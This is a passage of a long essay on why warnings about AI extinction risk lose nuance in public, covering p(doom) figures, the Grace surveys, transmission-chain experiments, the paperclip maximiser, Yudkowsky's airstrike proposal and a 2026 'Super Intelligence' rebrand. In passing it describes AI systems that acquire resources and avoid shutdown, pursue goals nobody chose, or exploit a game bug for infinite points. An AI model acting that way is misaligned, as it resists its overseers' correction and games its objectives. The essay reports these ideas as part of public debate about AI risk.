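Amanda Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, thinks that these figures are worse than useless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of safety data, while AI extinction has never happened, so there is nothing to put into an equation. The number gets its authority from the speaker's reputation. Asking more experts doesn't help, in her view, because averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She points to a forecasting exercise from 2022 with 169 participants, in which answers within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. (Her own article quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly and a few lines later turns it into "by 2030".)

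Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects instead that waiting to see what happens is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recommended that method, with a defined event and a deadline, after showing that many pundits make predictions too vague to be wrong. Ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't refute Hubinger's estimate, which allowed up to a 90% chance of survival. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but failed to consider that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. In his view, the useful conversations are about how to regulate AI and prevent particular harms, and he questions whether trading p(doom) figures is a good way to begin them. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not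 unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Subjective numbers can also depend heavily on how someone asks for them, unlike an insurer's measurement of fire risk. In one study from 2023, researchers showed people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. Katja Grace, who runs a large survey of AI researchers, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she knows of only one such finding, and doubts that someone who means 0.0001% would write 5% by accident.

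The best defence of stating a guess is that people have to act on guesses anyway. A government is betting on how large the risk is whether it restricts AI companies or leaves them alone. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is making the decision. Researchers' numbers also refuted the common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. Even inaccurate numbers could refute it, as long as they were above zero.

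Rough numbers can also show whether a problem deserves attention. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. The 0.1 is a guess, but the work would still be worth doing if the true figure were a tenth of that.

Shendruk's argument also proves less than her tone suggests. If no data support 10%, none support 0.01% either, so a listener who rejects the number has no reason to conclude that AI is safe. She and Gold are right that the figure isn't based on measurement, which is a good reason for the speaker to say so when giving it. Hubinger's "I personally think" made it clear that the estimate was his own, but not that he had reached it without a method.

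### How a survey becomes "researchers say 10%"

Reporters who distrust one person's guess can quote a survey instead. But a survey collects opinions, so a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion without improving our knowledge of the risk.

Grace's team has run its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Alexander reports that the latest round had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics, and that over half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Almost half may have answered less than 10%, and some of the rest may have answered 90%. Shortening this to "researchers say there is a 10% chance of extinction" turns a count of people into a single estimate and attributes it to all of them.

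Interpreting the 2023 round depends on details that a headline leaves out. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. According to AI Impacts, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. Some bias may remain if frightened researchers were more likely to respond, but they alone can't have produced that median.

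Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The first asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The second added "within the next 100 years" and also had a median of 5%. The third asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, and its median was 10%. This is inconsistent with the first result, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. People also answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

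The choice of average matters even more. For the first version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. To see how both can be right, suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, while the mean is the total divided by five, 16.2%, because the one very high answer pulls it up. Two of the five, or 40%, gave at least 10%. A reporter could truthfully write that the typical researcher says 5%, that the average is 16%, or that four in ten say at least 10%, and each would give readers a different impression of the same five people.

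*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which reports the survey, also makes a mistake here. It states that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. The higher figure can't be correct, because if more than half of the people answering a question had chosen a number above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%, and none of the medians was. The correct wording must be "at least 10%", and the difference matters because so many people answer exactly 10%. The range also makes it hard to tell whether researchers had become more worried by 2024, since on one wording of the question just over half of them had already answered 10% or more in 2023.

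The survey question also covered more than extinction. Humans who had permanently lost all power to AI systems would count as "disempowered" even if everyone were still alive. Grace's team chose the broad wording to cover anything that would effectively end humanity's future, and nobody can now separate extinction from disempowerment in the answers. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

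Several reports used this wording or something close to it. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) drops disempowerment and adds a condition that wasn't in the question, that AI must first become smarter than humans. "Claim" also suggests that the researchers had come forward with a warning, when they were answering a survey. IFLScience quotes the full outcome but calls the 5% a mean, when the mean was three times as high. Two other articles are more accurate without a long explanation. TIME's *Katja Grace* says, in about the same space, that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is hostile and objects to the way the question was framed, but it reports the answers accurately.

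A more precise question can produce a much larger number. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among *superforecasters* (people with outstanding forecasting records). These figures don't conflict with the 5%, because an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction. But a headline could defensibly put "AI catastrophe" next to either the 5% or the higher figures, and few readers would guess how different the events were.

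### Perhaps the public heard correctly

A comparison from Axios suggests that the public's alarm was reasonable. In it, Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. Nobody would board such an aircraft, even if told that the figure was only a subjective probability.

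Inside an AI lab, "10%" may be shorthand for great uncertainty, but explaining that to the public might make things worse. Aircraft makers have to show that a design is safe before it can carry passengers, and regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If the head of safety can't calculate the risk, that uncertainty keeps the aircraft on the ground.

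The worked example supports this reply too. A listener who mistakes the guess for a calculation ends up with an estimate of 9.1%, while one who understands it perfectly ends up with 2.8%, which is still one flight in 36. Anyone who would refuse to board at 9.1% would also refuse at 2.8%, and probably at the 1% they started with. So a person can be badly wrong about how Hubinger got his number and still draw the right conclusion from it.

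Insiders may react less strongly than the public because they have grown used to the odds. They have been exchanging such figures since the late 2000s, and Gowers observes that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. He also admits that he avoided the subject for a while because he feared what it would oblige him to do. No one has measured whether repetition dulls insiders' alarm, and some of them are clearly still alarmed. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", which is more or less what the public said.

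The comparison with boarding a plane is imperfect. Passengers think about the plane they are about to board, whereas Hubinger was worried about the next generation of models and called the risk from current ones low. Someone who wants today's chatbots switched off because of his number has misread it. A passenger can also avoid the danger by staying at home, but a company that stops building AI doesn't remove the risk, because its rivals can continue. And people do sometimes accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation when they expect to die without it. An insider who sees AI the same way, because it could lead to cures for diseases, could accept odds that airline passengers would refuse.

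But those arguments are about whether the risk is worth taking, and the patient normally gets to decide about the operation. They don't show that the public misunderstood the warning. The alarm also isn't confined to people who have never heard of p(doom). *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of national security professionals, including former senior US officials and retired military officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the most they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. That majority includes those who found the risk just tolerable, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It came out on 2 September, six days before Coxon's post, so the respondents had not got the idea from Hubinger.

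## Why does less of an argument survive as the audience grows?

Hubinger's ">10%" was short enough for strangers to repeat in full, but his reasons would take hours to explain. Most people who saw the number probably never saw an argument for it.

People in the AI risk community described this problem years before Coxon resigned. The best-known account is Raymond Arnold's short 2019 essay *You Have About Five Words*, which also circulates as *You Get About Five Words*. Arnold, who works on LessWrong, asks how much detail every member of a group is likely to know, and how that changes as the group grows.

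With one colleague, you can talk. Three hours every working day at 100 words a minute comes to about 4.3 million words a year, and you can clear up misunderstandings as they appear. This works for up to about four people. Ten people can't all question you at length, but they might agree to read a few books. A hundred people might each read a few books too, but they won't choose the same ones, so the only reading they all share is several blog posts. A thousand people might share a single post. Arnold concludes that you "have about five words" if you want to coordinate thousands.

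The essay opens with a warning that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", but the guesses follow a pattern. The last column of the table starts from Arnold's figure for ten people and is based on the assumption that a group ten times as large shares a tenth as many words.

| Audience | What everyone can share | Arnold's word count | Count if it shrank in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
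| 1 person | A year of daily conversation | 4.3 million | 2 million |
| 10 people | A few books | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 people | Several blog posts, perhaps adding up to a book | Up to 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 people | One blog post | Not given | 2,000 |
| Thousands | A slogan | About 5 | 400 (for 5,000 people) |

For audiences of up to a thousand people, the guesses stay fairly close to the proportional rule, but then they drop much faster. The rule would leave 5,000 people with 400 words in common, enough for a short news story, while Arnold's guess is only five. Something besides audience size has to explain that last drop.

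One reader made a related complaint, asking whether 100,000 people would get only one word. In a later review of the essay, Arnold put the limit at two to seven words. Once an idea has spread far enough, it passes between people who are "only kinda paying attention" or have read only the headline, so it has to fit in working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once. If that's right, the limit comes from inattentive listeners, and a message that has already reached ten thousand strangers doesn't need to get much shorter to reach a hundred million.

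### Walmart, religion and Harry Potter

Readers objected that much larger groups coordinate on far more than five words. Walmart employs 2.2 million people. One reader described a religious community of about two million whose members recite a 245-word creed twice a day and read an 80,000-word text together every year.

Arnold replied that these groups make a special effort. A religion can press its members to read the same text, although changing the text later may cause a political fight. A firm has managers and trainers, who each talk to a few people. Arnold once worked in a supermarket where the message to all staff came down to the company's four virtues, which began and ended the manager's welcome speech: integrity, respect, teamwork and responsibility. A colleague taught the practical details of running a till or baking one-to-one, spending several weeks explaining the work and correcting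 mistakes.

This reply preserves the claim but narrows it to say that nuance doesn't reach a large audience unless someone sets up a system to convey it. No such system exists for the public audience of AI warnings. Nobody gives strangers on X three weeks of training or can require them to read all five of Marks's points.

Another objection is that coordinating people differs from informing them. Arnold's limit applies to what everyone in an audience knows, which matters when people have to act together or argue about the same thing. One person can still learn a great deal from a long interview that none of their neighbours has read, and millions of people have read the Harry Potter books, which are far longer than a blog post, because they enjoy them. By Arnold's estimate, if a book's ideas reach a thousand people, about 100 of them read it, at most half of those carefully, a couple of hundred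 skim it, and the rest pick up a few points second-hand.

A warning about AI can serve both purposes. Some people who saw Hubinger's reply may have gone on to read about alignment, and they aren't limited to five words. But a politician who wants to know what voters took from the warning has to look at what they all took from it. That shared part may be small even for a short text, since Coxon's first post drew far more views than his third. In 2019, a reader of Arnold's essay listed some four-word messages, including "AI will kill us", so the slogan lacked a "could" even among insiders.

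### The fidelity model

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. It has close ties to the companies leading the AI boom, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, once based its media policy on the problem of lost nuance.

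Kerry Vaughan set out the reasoning for the Centre in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017). Vaughan starts from the children's game of telephone, in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it down a line. Writing the message down at each step would preserve more of it, and forwarding an email would preserve every word. But Vaughan worried more about ideas losing their detail and the arguments around them than about garbled words.

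The model rates a channel on four features: how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback and can adjust. A heated political argument on X fails on all four. A long conversation in person does well on all four, and a conference lasting several days does nearly as well. A repost on X copies the original exactly, but it adds no room for detail and puts the words into the middle of an argument.

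Vaughan's main example is *earning to give*, taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Supporters had written a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis about when this makes sense. A newspaper headline shortened this to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan also drew on an argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt, another member of the movement, that publicity can backfire because hearing about an idea in an off-putting form can make people less likely to adopt it later. The Centre therefore moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts, academic work and meetings in person.

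### Did staying away from reporters help?

Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, objects that the Centre based this policy on a few anecdotes. A diluted idea may still do good. Arepo thinks animals have benefited both from the animal rights movement, which spread an altered version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument, and from people who eat less meat, a weaker version of the veganism he advocated. Many people who roughly understand an idea could achieve more than a few who understand it perfectly.

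Arepo also points out that journalists write their stories even if supporters refuse to talk. Critics then supply more of the material. When a hotel in Blackpool began offering free lodging to altruists, a reporter from The Economist came to visit and the residents turned him away. His article ended with a local hotelier complaining about the residents' noise, though nobody knows what he would have written if they had welcomed him. The woman who had advised against the visit replied that she had relied mostly on her own experience with journalists, not on the Centre's policy.

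Neither side in the discussion under Arepo's post had much evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given such interviews regretted it, because the journalists had twisted their words. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German organisation that promotes effective charities, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years and had only positive experiences. But he mostly talked about charities that help people today, which are easier to explain than the risks of superintelligence. One commenter suggested, half joking, that people flip a coin over each interview request and compare the resulting articles. Without a test like that, it's hard to tell whether an interview made an article worse or the article would have been bad anyway.

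Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defended caution on different grounds. Surveys suggested only about 5% of members had joined because of media coverage, although that was how most people had heard of the movement. A small media presence might therefore keep nearly all the recruits and create far fewer enemies. This argument is reasonable for a group looking for members, but it works less well for someone trying to warn the public, because a warning that reaches only potential colleagues misses most of the people it concerns.

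The Centre's policy changed several times. Todd dates the strictest version to about 2017–2019. By 2022, staff at the Centre and two other organisations were preparing to seek coverage, and their post *EA will likely get more attention soon* acknowledged that the earlier caution had made them miss opportunities to explain their work. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, one of the movement's most prominent supporters, was accused of fraud. According to Todd, the Centre went back to engaging less. *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA* later described the goal as giving outsiders an "accurate, and positive impression". Those two aims conflict whenever the accurate news is bad.

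In March 2025, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in *Stewardship* that the community had "let critics define us". The progress report *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) says the Centre is exploring "proactive media pitching", though its communications team ended 2025 with three people instead of the planned seven. The Centre has stopped avoiding the media, but it has kept the theory that led it to do so. In April 2026 its website still carried *Models of Community Building*, which describes mass media as low-fidelity and favours local, in-person contact and nuanced research.

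### Passing a risk from person to person

Arnold and Vaughan argued mainly from experience. Psychologists have tested part of the idea with *transmission chains*, in which one person reads some material and describes it to a second, who describes it to a third, and so on.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 such chains and analysed up to ten people in each. Participants discussed triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical that almost none of them had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of triclosan's benefits and harms, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on.

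The researchers split the conversations into units of information and tracked each one. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the last, all of them distorted. People further along also added seven new units, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20% per step. At that rate, about one in five of the units that reached the third person would reach the tenth.

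Different chains also kept different facts. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87% were missing by the tenth. The messages ended up being about Greenpeace protests in one chain, breastfeeding in another and environmental damage in a third. This fits Arnold's claim that large groups share little, although the cause here was retelling rather than a lack of reading time.

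Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. The paper's fitted curves imply that by the tenth person, the number of reassuring statements had fallen to about 11% of its starting level and the number of alarming ones to about 24%. A message that started evenly balanced would therefore end up about 69% alarming. Participants who were more worried about triclosan tended to shift the message further towards its dangers, but the correlation was weak (0.25), and some made the message more reassuring.

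Moussaïd and colleagues estimate that listeners then moved about 45% of the way from their previous level of concern towards the tone of the message they heard. The same weighted average describes how someone might respond to an expert's "10%". A person who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of concern and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to about 64, and would then be likely to pass on a slightly more negative message.

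The team used computer simulations to extend this loop beyond ten people. A balanced message soon matched the worries of the people passing it along, or became reassuring if they weren't worried. After 50 retellings, nearly every message was strongly positive or strongly negative, and the original had little influence on what anyone believed. If warnings about AI spread this way, what a community hears after many retellings depends mostly on what its members already thought.

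### Does it help to read the original?

Triclosan is not very frightening, but one of the two risks studied in *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) was a *dread risk*, meaning one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. The researchers recruited 154 people for 14 chains with eight positions each. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, the dread risk, and seven with food additives, the milder one. The first person in each chain read four documents, about 1,500 words in all, containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and then wrote a message for the next person.

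The researchers split each chain in two at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message, while in the other they also read the original documents. The second branch is roughly like someone hearing about Coxon from a friend and then reading the thread.

Facts disappeared and changed at similar rates for both topics, but an average of 74% of statements were negative in the chains about nuclear energy, compared with 65% in the chains about food. Jagiello and Hills also conclude that messages about nuclear energy, the dread risk, became negative more rapidly, but the evidence for that is weaker. Although negativity rose significantly only in the nuclear chains, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.62). The experiment therefore leaves open whether dread makes messages turn negative faster.

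Fear in general doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, either. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020), a later experiment with the same triclosan articles, found that people under acute stress amplified the risk less.

The sixth person distorted 20% of statements after seeing the original documents, compared with 61% without them. Seeing the documents had less effect on tone. In the nuclear chains, both branches were still significantly more negative than the first person's message, and the difference between the branches was not significant (p = 0.157). Jagiello and Hills call the re-exposure "ineffectual in reducing bias", which is a little too strong, because an experiment with only seven chains per topic could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

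Neither of the two chain experiments was about AI, and the comparison has limits. The participants started from balanced material, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were sounding an alarm. Most participants also had a single source, while someone on X can see dozens of versions and click through to the original. Still, extinction caused by AI fits the description of a dread risk, and the experiments suggest that a reassuring statement like Hubinger's remark about today's models would be lost early. Several reports left that remark out.

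### Selection without misquotation

The people who reread the documents wrote more accurately, but their messages about nuclear energy stayed negative. This shows that a message can change in two ways. One is *decay*, in which the facts become garbled. The other is *selection*, in which people pass on some facts and leave out others, so the overall picture can shift even when each fact stays correct.

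Outside the laboratory, selection also works on whole statements. Suppose that 100 researchers each post an honest estimate of the risk from AI. Ninety say 1% and ten say 50%, so the average is 5.9%. If a platform shows each of the alarming posts to 20 times as many people as each of the others, 200 of every 290 posts that readers see will contain the 50% estimate, and the average estimate they see will be about 35%. Nobody has misquoted anyone, and every post would pass the five-part test for distortion. A platform can produce this effect just by favouring posts that people react to, even if it doesn't favour alarm as such.

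Something like this may have happened with p(doom). The well-known people whose estimates circulate in the press mostly give 10% or more, while the median in Katja Grace's 2023 survey was 5% on two of the three wordings of the question. The comparison is rough, partly because well-known researchers may have thought about the question more than most. But a reader who knew only the famous estimates would overestimate how worried the typical researcher is.

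Editors also select what to include. A journalist who commented on *EA will likely get more attention soon* explained that many thoughtful reporters work for publications whose editors and audiences expect a particular kind of story, and that reporters lose control of much of an article once they file it. The effective altruism movement had also published far more than anyone could read before a deadline. A bad journalist could cherry-pick from that material, and a hurried one might get only a fleeting impression of it, so either could quote the movement accurately and still misrepresent it.

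Warnings also lose nuance when people who disagree with the best-known version don't speak up. Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that a movement which paid for mosquito nets and campaigned for cheaper housing is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. Olvera writes that many of its members disagree, including some who work on AI safety, but that much of the movement isn't speaking up.

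Vaughan's model leaves out a drawback of careful people staying away from reporters. They avoid being misrepresented, but editors then have fewer careful statements to choose from, and the public picture can become less accurate.

Editors are sometimes right to lead with the most striking statement. Hubinger's public criticism of his own company was news, and it deserved more attention than another assurance that the company takes safety seriously. But readers who see only statements like his can't tell how many of his colleagues would agree.

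## How do terms, thought experiments and conditional claims change meaning in public?

A statement can reach the public in full and still change meaning if it relied on something only its first audience knew. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* names this gap and measures it by the number of steps or concepts one person would have to share with another before a particular point could get across.

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that people habitually underestimate how much background their listeners lack. In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned from the history of science why simplicity counts for so much. Someone without that training finds the argument mildly interesting and thinks the biologist arrogant for treating it as decisive, while the biologist concludes that the listener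 is an idiot. The remedy is to start from something the listener already accepts and build up from there, but Yudkowsky thinks explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. They also can't tell listeners that they lack a dozen steps of background, because the listeners will feel patronised.

Yudkowsky traces the habit to prehistoric bands of at most 200 people, in which everyone shared the same background knowledge. He doesn't test this explanation, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it.

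Someone who takes Hubinger's warning seriously usually already believes that companies are trying to build systems smarter than people. They also believe that developers train these systems instead of programming them, that training can leave a system with goals nobody chose, and that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A listener who has never encountered these ideas hears "AI could kill all humans" without the reasons for it, and Yudkowsky predicts that such a listener will think the speaker is crazy.

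Experts often fail to notice the gap. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this failure the *curse of knowledge*. In their experiments, people who knew companies' actual profits had to predict what people who didn't know them would guess, and they couldn't ignore what they knew even when it was in their interest. In a better-known experiment, from her 1990 Stanford dissertation, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out famous songs on a table and estimate how often a listener would recognise them. The tappers expected about half to be recognised, because they had the melody in their heads as they tapped. The listeners, who heard only knocking, named 3 songs out of 120.

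Colleagues, reporters, rivals and strangers may all read the same online post. Alice Marwick and danah boyd called this *context collapse* in a 2011 paper about Twitter. They used an example from the media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz: the civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones, until he had to choose a single style for broadcasts that reached both. Coxon had a similar difficulty when he asked researchers about "a superintelligent RL run" in a thread that anyone could read. Strangers needed an explanation that his colleagues would have found tedious, and he couldn't write a separate version for each group on X.

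### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known thought experiment about AI risk concerns a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky mentioned such a machine on a mailing list in March 2003, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version the same year.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the paperclip example twice. The first use is in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. There, Bostrom writes that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and that its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. This passage mentions no factory owner and no order to make paperclips. Later, the paper describes a scenario in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine converts first the earth and then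 parts of space into paperclip plants.

The example depends on two more general claims. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A more intelligent machine therefore wouldn't necessarily reject making paperclips as pointless. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring computing power and raw materials. In the example, the machine kills people because it uses up the resources they need to live.

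Popular versions of the story usually begin with someone giving an instruction. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, calls it a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" and asks readers to imagine giving an AI one objective. TDWI's *the thought experiment behind ai alignment* (2026) compares it to a game-playing program that found a bug worth infinite points and exploited it instead of playing. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sums up the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." These accounts keep much of the argument, and Arun's includes the point that the machine needn't hate anyone, but they change where the goal comes from.

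According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many people thought the paperclip example was about *outer alignment failure*, in which humans give an AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant *inner alignment failure*, in which humans try to give an AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. The site has renamed the example after paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask an AI to make.

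The two failures need different remedies. If the problem is a careless instruction, a more careful one might fix it. The factory owner could ask for exactly a million paperclips and add that nobody may get hurt. Bostrom later argued that even a fixed number might not be safe, since the machine could keep using resources to check that it had counted correctly. But if training can produce goals that nobody chose, better wording doesn't help, because developers have no reliable way to make the machine adopt the instruction as its goal. Marks described this second problem when he wrote that developers can only nudge how an AI behaves. Someone who knows only the factory story may reasonably wonder why Anthropic doesn't write better instructions.

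The public isn't solely to blame for the factory story, though. Bostrom's second passage involves a mistake by the designers and ends with the advice to "be careful about what we wish for", which is the moral of a story about wishes. As the NZ Herald quotes him, he told an audience in Santa Fe about a superintelligence "whose only goal" was paperclips and didn't explain how it got that goal. Careless objectives also cause real trouble, as the program with the infinite points shows, so the factory story is still a valid warning, but about a different problem.

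The evidence for what Yudkowsky originally meant is also rather thin. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* entry shows that it once presented the inner-alignment lesson as his original intention, until an editor changed the wording to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. In the discussion of the January 2023 LessWrong post *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, someone complains that he waited a decade and then clarified the matter in "a not-very-clear tweet". The discussion also raises the worry that people who rightly dismiss the scenario, because no one will actually build a paperclip maximiser, may conclude too much from this.

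Insiders meanwhile kept using "paperclip maximizer" as shorthand. A comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, a page explaining the idea, says that someone who expects an AI to "become a paperclip maximizer" doesn't necessarily mean that it will want paperclips, or anything a human would understand, only that its goal won't be very close to what people want. An outsider can't tell this from the phrase alone.

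### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky wrote for a general audience in TIME in March 2023, a week after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking the specialised chips used for them. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

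Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres applies only if an international agreement exists, a country is building a prohibited cluster anyway, and a government carries out the attack. "Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centres" leaves out these conditions, and some people quoted his article as a call for violence. A Vice headline presented him as preferring nuclear war to the development of advanced AI. He had written that preventing AI extinction scenarios should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky sees those two statements as close because he expects superhuman AI built in anything like present circumstances to kill everyone. If readers expect only better chatbots, he sounds to them as if he prefers nuclear war to ordinary technical progress.

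Yudkowsky answered in an addendum that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and a treaty may need sanctions or even a war to be effective. He had been frank about this use of force so that readers could argue that the treaty wasn't worth it. He thought it shameful to call a proposal for law and treaty "violence" just because its author had admitted what enforcement involves.

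His critics still have a good case. The target would be a country that never accepted the ban, so bombing it would be an act of war, unlike police enforcing a law on citizens. Yudkowsky also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. It is fair to summarize his position as being willing to risk nuclear war to stop large training runs, which is not much milder than the headline.

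Yudkowsky's condition is also a weaker defense than it seems. Christiano warns about what follows if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, which he wants them to avoid. But Yudkowsky was urging governments to make the agreement his condition describes, so the willingness to strike is part of his plan. Someone who reads the whole passage can therefore call the plan reckless without misunderstanding it.

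Context collapse doesn't excuse his wording, because he chose a mass-market magazine and could have guessed which sentence people would repeat. The most unfair retellings left out the word "governments", so a reader might think he was encouraging individuals to attack data centres.

### One word for two subjects

Specialists reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was good only at chess.

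Since September 2026, the US government has used nearly the same word for AI in general. President Donald Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" and ran a poll on his social network before announcing "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September, two weeks after Coxon's thread. The next day, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term already described hypothetical machines with greater than human abilities.

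Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September. It directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and states that the branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. Trump's own reason is that the new name sounds better and is more accurate.

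The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." Under that definition, an email spam filter counts as Super Intelligence, and the chess computer Deep Blue almost certainly does too. The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order changes the terminology, but not which technologies federal law covers, unless Congress amends the statutes. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition.

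In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warns companies that they will have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. In public debate, by contrast, people can now use one word for two subjects without noticing. The space and the capital letters distinguish the two meanings in writing but not in speech.

| Statement | With the specialist meaning | With the order's meaning |
|---|---|---|
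| Christiano: if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, we will lose control of it | A warning about a future system | A prediction that has already failed, since such systems have existed for decades |
| Senator Bernie Sanders: Congress should ban superintelligence | A ban on AI far beyond human ability | A ban on spam filters and chatbots |
| Trump: "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" | A race to build minds that outperform everyone | Competition in an existing industry |

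The first row shows how redefining one term can make a warning's condition already true. Christiano's warning is conditional, but under the order's definition, people met the condition long ago. A listener who uses that definition could conclude that Christiano was wrong, or that humans have already lost control.

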